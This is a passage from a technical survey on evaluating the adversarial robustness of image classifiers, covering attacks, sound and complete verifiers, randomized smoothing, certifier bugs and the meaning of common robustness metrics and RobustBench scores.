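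Attacks designed around a specific weakness can also find failures that AutoAttack misses. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews several examples. One attack, designed for cases where one part of the loss dominates the gradient and misdirects the search, outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Another study found that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at some settings.

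Talluri also describes the failure of diffusion purification, a defence in which a generative model cleans each image before classification. Earlier tests had calculated the gradients through this process incorrectly and sampled too few of its random outcomes. The defence resembled the guided denoiser of 2018, which had been tested with a similar mistake. Talluri's own software checks for gradient masking before running attacks that need a lot of computation. Of the cases it flagged, 92% were genuine, but this figure doesn't measure how many cases it missed.

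A large difference between two attack success rates can come from the choice of inputs instead of search error. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* gives some training images a wrong label, trains the network on them and then looks for perturbations that restore the original label. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this succeeded on 91.10% of the images for which the network had learned the wrong label. An ordinary attack at the same budget of 8/255 succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images. The difference doesn't show that the ordinary attack missed anything, because it comes mainly from the audit's use of images chosen to be near a decision boundary.

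Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, one at an L-infinity budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. Their average losses at the end of the attack were similar, at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not measure robustness and that the number of steps before the network misclassifies an input distinguishes the networks better.

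The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Durgule recorded those losses at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks had robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%. Similar losses are not surprising there. The number of steps before failure is also not an independent check on the attack, because it includes the final outcome, with inputs that survive all 20 steps counted as robust to that run.

Durgule judged that 20 steps were enough because the losses had levelled off. But in Croce and Hein's experiments, PGD with a fixed step size often levelled off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached on the same networks, so a plateau may not be the highest loss an attack can find. In the three-class example, the loss stops rising at a point that the classifier labels correctly, even though there is a harmful perturbation within the budget.

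## Certificates and two-sided bounds on the risk

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) shows a handwritten eight for which PGD found no harmful perturbation in 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. An exhaustive search under the same limit on perturbation size found one that makes the network label the image "two".

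A certificate rules out such misses, because it is a proof that no admissible perturbation makes the input fail. A program that looks for certificates is a verifier or certifier. On a test set, let $\hat A$ again be the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels or an attack breaks, and let $\hat C$ be the certified accuracy, the share that the classifier labels correctly and a verifier certifies. The share that really fails, $\hat R$, then satisfies

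$$\hat A\ \le\ \hat R\ \le\ 1-\hat C.$$

The distance between the two bounds is the share of undecided inputs, which no attack has broken and no verifier has certified.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if every input it certifies is robust, and complete if it certifies every robust input. The upper bound on the risk requires only soundness. An incomplete verifier fails to certify some robust inputs, which makes the bound higher than necessary but still valid. An unsound verifier can make the bound lower than the risk.

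Complete verifiers also leave inputs undecided when they run out of time. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, then tried a faster approximate proof, and counted the image as a failure if neither succeeded. Their verified error rates may therefore overstate the true rates.

### Interval bounds through a two-unit network

Interval bound propagation is one of the cheapest incomplete methods. It replaces each input value with the interval of values that the budget allows, and calculates an interval for every unit in the network, layer by layer. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix $W$ and adds $b$, intervals with midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$ become intervals with

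$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Most verifiers are for networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two ReLUs and two labels, and the correct label's score exceeds the other's by

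$$m=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)-0.5.$$

The classifier is right when the margin $m$ is positive. At the input $(1,0)$, both units output 1 and $m$ is 1.5. With an L-infinity budget of 0.2, each coordinate has half-width 0.2, so $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ both have midpoint 1 and half-width 0.4. Each unit therefore outputs between 0.6 and 1.4, and the margin is at least $0.6+0.6-0.5=0.7$, which certifies the input at this budget.

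| Budget | Output of each unit | Interval bound on the lowest margin | True lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 0 to 2.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0 to 2.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The bound is too low because it adds the lowest outputs of both units, which cannot occur together. The first unit is lowest when $x_2$ falls and the second when $x_2$ rises. Intervals certify this input only for budgets below 0.375, although its pointwise robustness is 0.75.

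At a budget of 0.6, we can still prove robustness by considering separately which units are on, meaning that their input is positive:

- If both are on, the margin is $2x_1-0.5$, which is at least 0.3 because $x_1$ is at least 0.4.
- If only the first is on, then $x_2\ge x_1$ and the margin is $x_1+x_2-0.5$, again at least 0.3. By symmetry, the same holds if only the second is on.
- Both can be off only if $x_1\le 0$, which the budget rules out.

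This method is complete. At a budget of 0.8, the first case gives a margin of −0.1 at the point $(0.2,0)$, a harmful perturbation.

### Why exact verification is hard

Within one on-off pattern, a linear program like the one in Bastani and colleagues' search can quickly determine whether there is a harmful perturbation. The difficulty is the number of patterns, which doubles with each added unit, from four for two units to $2^{100}$ for 100 units.

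No known method avoids this difficulty in general. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, study whether some input within given limits makes a ReLU network's output fall within other given limits. The search for a harmful perturbation under an L-infinity budget is a question of this kind. They prove that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a "yes" is quick to check given a suitable hint, here the on-off pattern, and that a fast method for the problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems that can be checked this way. Nobody has found such a method.

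The proof turns logical formulas into networks. Each variable in the formula becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and small groups of units compute "and", "or" and "not". The network can produce a chosen output exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, and deciding that is a classic NP-complete problem. The inputs are real numbers, however, so the construction has to exclude values such as 0.3. An earlier proof by Katz and colleagues failed at this step. Sälzer and Lange repair it with two ReLUs that compute

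$$\max(0,\tfrac12-x)+\max(0,x-\tfrac12)-\tfrac12,$$

which is zero only if $x$ is 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks only four units wide. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that the problem reduces to a single linear program when the network has no ReLUs or other nonlinear units. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

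These results are about the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. In the two-unit example at a budget of 0.2, the intervals show that both units are always on, so only one pattern remains. Branch-and-bound verifiers use this by first calculating bounds that are quick to compute, then splitting the problem into cases only where those bounds are inconclusive. Training can also keep the number of cases small, as Gowal and colleagues did by including the interval bounds in the training loss.

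### Randomized smoothing

Another way to get a certificate is to replace the network with a classifier that is easier to analyse. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier $f$. Their smoothed classifier $g$ outputs the label that $f$ is most likely to give when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every input value. Suppose $f$ gives the top label to noisy copies of $x$ with probability at least $p_A$, and every other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ keeps its label under every L2 perturbation smaller than

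$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$.

The proof uses the worst-case base classifier. Perturbing the input by $\delta$ shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$. Among two-label classifiers that give the top label to 90% of the original noisy copies, the one whose top-label share falls most has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Its share falls from 90% to $\Phi(1.28-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which reaches one half when $\|\delta\|_2=1.28\sigma$. Any other base classifier that starts at 90% keeps its majority at least that far. The argument does not depend on how $f$ works, so it applies to networks of any size.

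The certificate covers $g$ but not the base classifier $f$, which may have a harmful perturbation very close to $x$. The certified accuracy of $g$ therefore gives no upper bound on the robust risk of $f$.

The certificate also has a stated probability of being wrong. Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by running $f$ on many noisy copies of the input and using a lower confidence limit. At 99.9% confidence, a test of 10,000 images will produce at most ten false certificates on average, which adds about 0.1 percentage points to the uncertainty about the risk. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the lower limit on $p_A$ is about 0.99993, so the radius is about 1.9 with $\sigma=0.5$.

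More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5, with a standard accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, they certified 12% with the best noise level, and standard accuracy was 44%.

### Networks that certify or abstain

The certificates so far describe a classifier's performance on test data. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) call this offline certification in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*. In what they call online certification, the system tries to certify each answer while in use. If it cannot, it abstains and passes the input to a fallback, such as a person.

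Lipschitz constants make certification fast enough to use online. A function with Lipschitz constant $K$ changes by at most $K$ times the distance its input moves. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a constant for the whole network. In the two-unit example, the L2 constants are $\sqrt2$ for the first layer, 1 for the ReLUs and $\sqrt2$ for the final sum, which multiply to 2. The margin is 1.5, so no L2 perturbation smaller than $1.5/2=0.75$ can change the label. That is the exact distance here, but for deep networks the product is often far too large unless training keeps it small.

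Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the check into the network as an extra label that means "abstain". If $j$ is the predicted label, $y_i$ the score of label $i$ and $K_i$ a Lipschitz constant for that score, the extra label's score is

$$\max_{i\neq j}\big[y_i+(K_i+K_j)\,\varepsilon\big].$$

The extra label's score is the rival's score plus the most that score could rise and the most the predicted label's score could fall within the budget. Suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 1, and every constant is 2. With a budget of 0.4, the extra label scores $3+4\times0.4=4.6$, which is below 5, so the network answers. With a budget of 0.6, it scores 5.4 and the network abstains. Leino and colleagues prove that whenever the network answers, the original classifier gives the same label for every perturbation within the budget.

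Unlike a certified accuracy measured beforehand, this guarantee holds even when new inputs come from a different population than the test set. A certificate shows that no manipulation within the budget changed the original classifier's label, but not that the label is correct. Lorenz and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they describe it as ensuring that nobody manipulated the input.

An attacker can still make the system abstain, because an input with a certificate may have neighbours within the budget that are too close to the decision boundary to be certified. The share of correct, certified answers therefore bounds the robust risk of the original classifier, but not how often an attacker can make the system abstain.

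### Certifiers that certify too much

A proof on paper does not guarantee that the program is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the software that Leino and colleagues had published. One was a bug that made it miscalculate Lipschitz constants for networks with very small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. The two changes cancel, so the network's answers stay essentially the same, but the software calculated constants that were far too small.

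The certifier gave this network a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 budget of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples for 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set, so the network's actual robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

The second flaw was that the software certified any input whose output scores were all equal, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. The third was that rounding could turn a very small Lipschitz constant into zero. Someone has to choose weights or inputs deliberately to exploit these flaws, so the flaws do not show that certified accuracies for ordinary networks are badly wrong. They matter most to someone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on the certifier to check it.

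Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that calculates with exact fractions, and proved its code correct with a program verifier. The proof still assumes that the classifier computes exactly, but real networks round at every step. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that this replacement also issued false certificates. For three normally trained networks, these occurred only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search around the certified test images found no false certificates at the usual budgets.

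Murray then added large constants inside the networks. These constants cancel in exact arithmetic but greatly increase rounding errors. Test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 digit images at an L2 budget of 0.3, and 24 of those certificates were false. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.141, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. Murray's own certifier adds a bound on the rounding error and rejects all of these false certificates.

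The order of operations can matter as much as the precision. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, calculating $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ from left to right gives 0, because $2^{53}+1$ rounds to $2^{53}$. Reordering the sum as $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums as hidden switches in a digit classifier. One version labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier they tested missed the switch in at least two of their networks.

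Evaluators can check a certifier by attacking the inputs it has certified. If they run the network as its users will, one successful attack proves that a certificate is false.

### One interval for search, proof and sampling

Suppose an evaluator tests a classifier on 1,000 inputs drawn independently from the population. The classifier mislabels 420 of them, either unperturbed or under attack. A sound verifier certifies that 500 others are classified correctly under every perturbation within the budget. The remaining 80 are undecided, so the risk on this sample is between 42%, if all 80 are robust, and 50%, if none are.

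To allow for sampling error, the evaluator puts a lower confidence limit on the rate of failures found and an upper limit on the rate of inputs without a certificate. With exact binomial limits at 97.5% confidence each, 420 failures among 1,000 inputs give a lower limit of about 39%, and 500 inputs without a certificate give an upper limit of about 53%. Each limit is wrong on at most 2.5% of samples, so the interval from 39% to 53% contains the robust risk with at least 95% confidence.

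Undecided inputs account for 8 of the interval's 14 percentage points, and sampling error accounts for about 3 on each side. Testing more inputs reduces only the sampling error. With 100,000 inputs in the same proportions, the interval would run from about 41.7% to 50.3%, and no number of inputs would make it narrower than 8 points. Narrowing it further requires an attack or verifier that decides more of the inputs. If longer runs of the attack and verifier broke 30 of the 80 undecided inputs and certified the other 50, the sample risk would be exactly 45%, and sampling error alone would give an interval of about 42% to 48%.

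For adversarial frequency, the evaluator also has to find out whether a perturbation can change the predicted labels of misclassified inputs. Suppose 50 of the 420 failures were wrong before any perturbation and nobody tested them further. The other 370 failures count toward the adversarial frequency and the 500 certified inputs do not, so the frequency on the sample lies between 37% and 50%.

If the certificates come from randomized smoothing, the interval applies to the smoothed classifier, and its upper end must be raised to allow for false certificates.

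### Current gaps between attacked and certified accuracy

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) report both figures for the same networks. They measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack and certified accuracy with branch-and-bound verifiers. Both papers train a network to be easy to certify while it learns from an adversarially trained "teacher" network. De Palma's figures are averages over six training runs. TinyImageNet is a smaller relative of ImageNet, and ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

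| Source | Images and L-infinity budget | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.19 |
| De Palma | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.35 |
| De Palma | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 32.30% | 27.61% | 4.69 |
| De Palma | ImageNet64, 1/255 | 18.35% | 14.12% | 4.23 |
| *Improving Certified Robustness* | Handwritten digits, 0.1 | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 |
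| *Improving Certified Robustness* | Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 |
| *Improving Certified Robustness* | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| *Improving Certified Robustness* | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
| *Improving Certified Robustness* | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |

Attacks and proofs together bound the sample risk of these networks to within about six points, and often more tightly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 0.85-point gap between the bounds is smaller than the sampling margin of about 0.9 points on each side. That network's robust risk on the population is between about 62.4% and 65.1%, and testing more images would narrow this range more than a better verifier would.

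The gap depends on training details as well as the method. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports a gap of 10.17 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 for networks retrained with De Palma's method in its own software, compared with 6.19 in De Palma's experiments.

Ordinary adversarial training produces networks that verifiers can hardly certify. De Palma's teacher for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had 73.26% accuracy under attack, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. At 8/255, the teacher had 41.62% accuracy under attack, and the verifier certified none of the first 500 images. The second paper gives its teachers' certified accuracy as approximately zero, but that figure is based on only ten images per teacher, and zero successes in ten is compatible with a rate as high as 26%.

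A missing certificate does not show that an input is vulnerable. The robust risk of De Palma's teacher at 8/255 could be anywhere from 58% to nearly 100%, so the teacher may be more or less robust than the certifiable network that learned from it. That network had an accuracy of 36.80% under attack. Its standard accuracy was 55.13%, much lower than the teacher's 78.16%.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses Lipschitz constants to certify networks with up to two billion parameters for L2 budgets. It reports no accuracy under attack, but the error rate on unperturbed images is still a lower bound on the risk. The paper's largest CIFAR-10 network labels 92.7% of test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at a budget of 36/255, so its sample risk is between 7.3% and 18.3%. On ImageNet at an L2 budget of 1, the paper's best certified accuracy is 22.4%, while Cohen and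 colleagues reached 37% in 2019 by accepting a small probability of false certificates.

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen slowly under the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% of test images in 2018, and a later, better-tuned version of their interval training reached 35.28%, about half a point below the 2026 figure of 35.84%. SortNet, a network with a different design whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, reaches 40.39%. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison has 75.28% accuracy under attack at the same budget, but no comparable certificate. Some of the 35-point difference between that figure and SortNet's may be robustness that verifiers cannot yet prove, and some may be failures that attacks have missed.

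## What the metrics reported in practice measure

Most papers report simpler metrics than an interval that combines an attack, a verifier and sampling error. The common metrics estimate different properties of the population, so they can rank the same classifiers differently.

### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

Robust accuracy and certified accuracy both estimate $1-R_{\text{rob}}$. Robust accuracy tends to be too high because attacks miss some failures, and certified accuracy tends to be too low because verifiers fail to certify some robust inputs.

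Neither figure separates ordinary errors from adversarial ones. A classifier with a robust accuracy of 60% might label every unaltered input correctly but fail on 40% of them under attack, or it might mislabel 40% of unaltered inputs and resist every attack on the rest. Readers need the standard accuracy to tell these cases apart.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate leaves out ordinary errors. It is usually the share of correctly labelled inputs that an attack then causes the classifier to mislabel. With a perfect attack, it would estimate

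$$\Pr[\text{changeable}\mid\text{correct}]=\frac{R_{\text{rob}}-R}{1-R},$$

which is the adversarial frequency among correctly labelled inputs. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, this is 4,406 of 97,725 inputs, or 4.5%, while the adversarial frequency over all inputs is 6.06% and the robust risk is 6.68%. A real attack misses some failures, so the reported rate tends to be too low.

Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack causes the model to misclassify, so a less accurate model can have a lower (better) attack success rate and also a lower (worse) robust accuracy. Suppose evaluators test two models on the same 1,000 inputs. Model A classifies 900 correctly, and the attack succeeds on 450 of them, giving an attack success rate of 50% and a robust accuracy of 45%. Model B classifies 600 correctly, and the attack succeeds on 240 of them, giving an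 attack success rate of 40% and a robust accuracy of 36%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 900 | 800 |
| Lost under attack | 300 | 220 |
| Correct after the attack | 600 | 580 |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 58% |
| Attack success rate | 33.3% | 27.5% |

Model A has the higher robust accuracy, but B has the lower attack success rate. B's 200 ordinary errors count against its robust accuracy and disappear from its attack success rate. (The 2-point lead in robust accuracy is also well within the unpaired sampling margin of about 4 points.)

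B may be less robust than A even on the inputs that B labels correctly. Suppose A also labels all of B's 800 correctly, and the attack defeats A on every one of the 100 inputs that only A gets right. On the 800 shared inputs, A then loses 200, or 25%, and B loses 27.5%. The attack's success rate is higher against A only because A also correctly labels 100 difficult inputs that B gets wrong without any attack. In the extreme case, the attack success rate against a constant classifier is zero.

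*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark for text classifiers, reports accuracy under attack, attack success rate and a "performance drop rate", the relative fall in accuracy. Model A's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, a relative drop of 33.3%. This equals its attack success rate, as it always does when the attack runs on every input the model classifies correctly. The benchmark also reports the average number of queries an attack needs to succeed. If that average covers only successful attacks, it has the same weakness as adversarial severity, because a defence that stops only the slowest attacks lowers the average and makes the model look easier to attack.

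### Mean and median minimal perturbation

Some papers avoid choosing a budget by reporting the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. This estimates the mean pointwise robustness, which is the area between the adversarial frequency curve and 100%:

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho]=\int_0^\infty\big(1-\mathrm{AF}(t)\big)\,dt.$$

Averaging hides how the distances are distributed. Suppose half of classifier A's inputs are at distance 1 from a label change and half at distance 9, while all of B's are at distance 4.

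| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 5 | 4 |
| Adversarial frequency at budget 2 | 50% | 0% |
| Adversarial frequency at budget 5 | 50% | 100% |

A has the larger mean, but B is much safer against an adversary with a budget of 2. At a budget of 5, A is safer.

The median is the budget at which adversarial frequency reaches 50%. In the earlier population of five images, it is 8 steps. It stays at 8 if the most robust image becomes even more robust, but also if the two smallest distances shrink almost to zero.

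Attacks tend to overestimate both averages, because the perturbation they find may not be the smallest one that works. But an evaluator can underestimate the mean by dropping inputs for which the attack finds no perturbation, since those inputs are often the most robust.

Papers also differ in how they treat misclassified inputs. Fawzi and colleagues measure the distance to a change in the classifier's own label, so their average does not depend on the correct labels. In *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020) give every misclassified input a distance of zero. If a classifier is right on 90% of inputs and every input is at distance 4 from a label change, the first convention gives a mean of 4 and the second gives 3.6.

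Giraudon and colleagues object to the mean distance because it depends on which inputs the evaluator tests. Even a perfect classifier has small distances for inputs near the border between two classes, so a test set with many such inputs gives a low average. They propose dividing each distance by $-\log(e^{\ell}-1)$, where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss on that input, so that difficult inputs count for more.

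The argument is exact for two-class logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. For a correctly labelled input, the function equals the absolute score $|w\cdot x+b|$, and the L2 distance to the boundary is that value divided by $\|w\|_2$. The ratio of the distance to the function's value is therefore $1/\|w\|_2$ for every such input.

However, this makes the measure depend on the classifier's confidence. Doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles every score and halves the new measure, but doesn't change any label or distance. The original objection is also weaker when the test inputs are a random sample from the population, because the mean's dependence on the sample is ordinary sampling error.

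### CLEVER

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates pointwise robustness without running an attack. It samples random points around an input and calculates at each one how steeply the correct label's lead over a rival changes. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope anywhere in the neighbourhood from the largest slopes in many batches of points. The score is the lead at the original input divided by this estimated slope.

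Certificates based on Lipschitz constants use the same ratio, but with a proven limit on the slope. CLEVER only estimates the slope, so its score cannot certify an input or demonstrate a failure. If the lead drops below zero in a steep, narrow strip that takes up one millionth of the neighbourhood, a sample of 10,000 random points has a 99% chance of missing the strip. The score can then be far larger than the true distance. It can also be too small if the steepest slope is somewhere that does not lead to the boundary. Averaging the scores over a test set adds the problems of the mean.

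### Accuracy under random corruptions

Wang and colleagues distinguish adversarial robustness from corruption robustness, which concerns unintended changes such as blur, snow or distorted signals. The usual test applies a fixed list of such changes to the test images. The resulting corruption accuracy estimates the classifier's average accuracy over the population of images and the listed changes.

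Corruption accuracy involves no adversary who chooses the worst change for each image, so it can greatly understate how many images are vulnerable. Suppose there are 15 corruptions and each makes the classifier fail on 10% of images, giving a corruption accuracy of 90%. If the same images fail every time, only 10% of images are vulnerable to at least one corruption, but if the failures are spread across different images, all of them may be.

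Corruption accuracy does not bound robust risk in either direction, because fog or a change in brightness can alter pixel values by much more than 8/255. Random noise within the budget is more informative, since any error it causes is an adversarial example, but correct classification under such noise is weak evidence of robustness. Fawzi and colleagues define robustness to noise as the largest radius at which a random perturbation has at most a chosen probability of changing the label. This radius is at least as large as the distance to the nearest label change, and often much larger.

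### The common metrics compared

Sampling error affects every figure in the table and can go in either direction. The third column covers the other errors.

| Reported figure | What it estimates | Direction of error | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | One minus robust risk, at one budget | Too high if the attack misses failures | Other budgets, and how many failures are ordinary errors |
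| Certified accuracy | One minus robust risk, at one budget | Too low if the verifier cannot decide | Other budgets, and how many uncertified inputs are robust |
| Attack success rate | Adversarial frequency among correctly labelled inputs | Too low if the attack misses failures | Inputs mislabelled before the attack |
| Mean minimal perturbation | Mean pointwise robustness | Usually too high | How many inputs fail within a given budget |
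| Median minimal perturbation | Budget at which adversarial frequency reaches 50% | Usually too high | How close the most vulnerable inputs are to failing |
| CLEVER | Pointwise robustness of one input | Either | Any proof that the input is robust or vulnerable |
| Corruption accuracy | Average accuracy over a list of corruptions | No search error, but no bound on robust risk | The worst change for each input |

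### Measures that cover several budgets

Robustness curves show the results at every perturbation budget. The best reason to publish them is that Risse and colleagues measured curves on CIFAR-10 that cross, so which classifier is more robust can depend on the budget. But curves do not always show which classifier is better, and an attack can distort a curve's shape by missing more failures at some budgets than at others.

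#### Adversarial hypervolume

Guo, Gong and colleagues, in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, compress the results at several budgets into one number that also takes account of confidence. For each image and each perturbation size, they look for the perturbation that most reduces the network's confidence in the correct label. Adversarial hypervolume is the area under the resulting curve, from size zero up to the budget, averaged over the test images. In their main experiments, confidence is

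$$\max\Big(0,\ 1+\frac{\ln p}{\ln m}\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label and $m$ is the number of labels. With ten labels, it is 1 when $p=1$, about 0.70 when $p=0.5$, and 0 when $p$ is 0.1 or less. If one replaced it with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the area would be the robust accuracy averaged over budgets.

Taking confidence into account can reverse the ranking of two networks. In Guo and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, one network had 72.35% accuracy under attack and a hypervolume of 0.702, while another had 60.27% accuracy and a hypervolume of 0.750. Guo and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the more accurate networks' lower average confidence, and suggest that this lower confidence may itself be a sign of robustness. If so, a higher hypervolume is not always better. Their training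 method, which uses perturbations of increasing size, produced the second-lowest L-infinity hypervolume of the eleven adversarially trained networks they tested.

Hypervolume has two further problems as a measure of robust risk. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant changes its confidence, and therefore its hypervolume, without changing any of its predicted labels. The confidence formula also gives a positive value for some wrong answers. If the correct label has a probability of 0.3 and another label has 0.4, the network is wrong but the formula gives 0.48.

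Guo and colleagues argue that hypervolume helps to compare weak defences, whose accuracies under attack are all close to zero. Smoothing each image left 5.91% accuracy at 8/255 and a hypervolume of 0.0105, while reducing the image's colour detail left 1.61% and 0.0394. The two measures rank these defences in opposite order, and differences this small could easily be search error. The calculation also assumes that PGD finds the true worst case at every perturbation size, but experiments with stronger attacks have often shown that it doesn't.

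#### Margin-drop coordinates

The margin-drop method that Huang and colleagues introduced in September 2026 also compares several "budgets", but these are numbers of attack steps, and the permitted perturbation size stays the same. One of the method's three quantities is the drift measure that predicted which networks would lose most of their apparent robustness under a longer attack.

Let $M$ be the correct label's lead over its closest rival on the unaltered image, and $L$ the largest reduction in that lead that a linear approximation predicts within the perturbation budget. Suppose one step reduces the lead by $D_1$ and a longer attack by $D_k$. The three coordinates are

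$$\lambda=\frac{M}{L},\qquad \kappa=\frac{L-D_1}{L},\qquad \rho_k=\frac{D_k-D_1}{L}.$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the drift, not pointwise robustness. The lead that remains after the attack, divided by $L$, is $\lambda+\kappa-1-\rho_k$. For example, suppose the lead is 3, the predicted reduction $L$ is 2, and the attack reduces the lead by 1.5 in one step and by 2.5 in ten steps. Then $\lambda=1.5$, $\kappa=0.25$ and $\rho_k=0.5$, so the remaining lead is $2\times(1.5+0.25-1-0.5)=0.5$, which matches $3-2.5$.

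The coordinates can distinguish networks on which a short attack does similar damage. A 10-step attack had almost the same effect on the networks DINO ViT-S/16 and SwinV2-Tiny, as measured by the median of $\rho_{10}-\kappa$. But their median drifts differed by 0.59, and SwinV2-Tiny lost 37.4 percentage points more than DINO ViT-S/16 when the attack grew to 200 steps. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern among images within one network. Among images with similar leads and similar results after 10 steps, 91.7% of those with low $\kappa$ and low drift survived 200 steps, compared with 33.3% of those with high $\kappa$ and high drift.

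The evidence that drift predicts later losses is fairly strong for ordinary pretrained networks. The rank correlation was 0.811 on the original 42 networks, 0.882 on 11 others, and 0.819 with an L-infinity budget. The 95% interval for the first figure is wide, from 0.42 to 0.95, after allowing for similarities within network families. The method is less useful for robustly trained networks. Four of them lost nothing between 10 and 200 steps, mainly because they started with much larger leads.

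Drift does not estimate robust risk. The coordinates also track only one rival label, although another label may overtake the correct one first. Allowing the rival to change lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.797.

### What a RobustBench score means

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy at a fixed norm and budget. It tests each model with AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks that other researchers have adapted to a particular model, especially where AutoAttack's own checks suggest that its figure is too high. The leaderboard uses the "best known robust accuracy", which is the lowest accuracy any accepted attack has produced. For one 2021 entry, AutoAttack gave 64.64% and the best known figure was 64.58%, a difference of six images in 10,000.

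A standard attack is more reliable on some classifiers than on others, so Croce and colleagues excluded classifiers from RobustBench if they have mostly zero gradients, have random components, or solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. These features often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier robust. RobustBench admits models with certificates but ranks them by the same attacks. It uses a separate test set, CIFAR-10-C, for common corruptions.

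The highest CIFAR-10 score in Bunzel's 2026 comparison is 75.28%, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The model is WideResNet-94-16, a large convolutional network, with an added step called MeanSparse that removes small variations in the network's internal values. After accounting for sampling error on 10,000 images, the score implies a robust risk of at least about 23.9%.

The RobustBench leaderboard may lag behind published research. In February 2026, a copy of its code page showed that the last update was 11 months earlier. Its top score is therefore the best among submitted models, and models that were not submitted may have done better.

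### Attack success rates for text and language models

For image classifiers, the norm and budget at least specify which changes to the input are allowed. Attack success rates for text often lack an equivalent specification, and recent studies question whether these rates can be compared at all.

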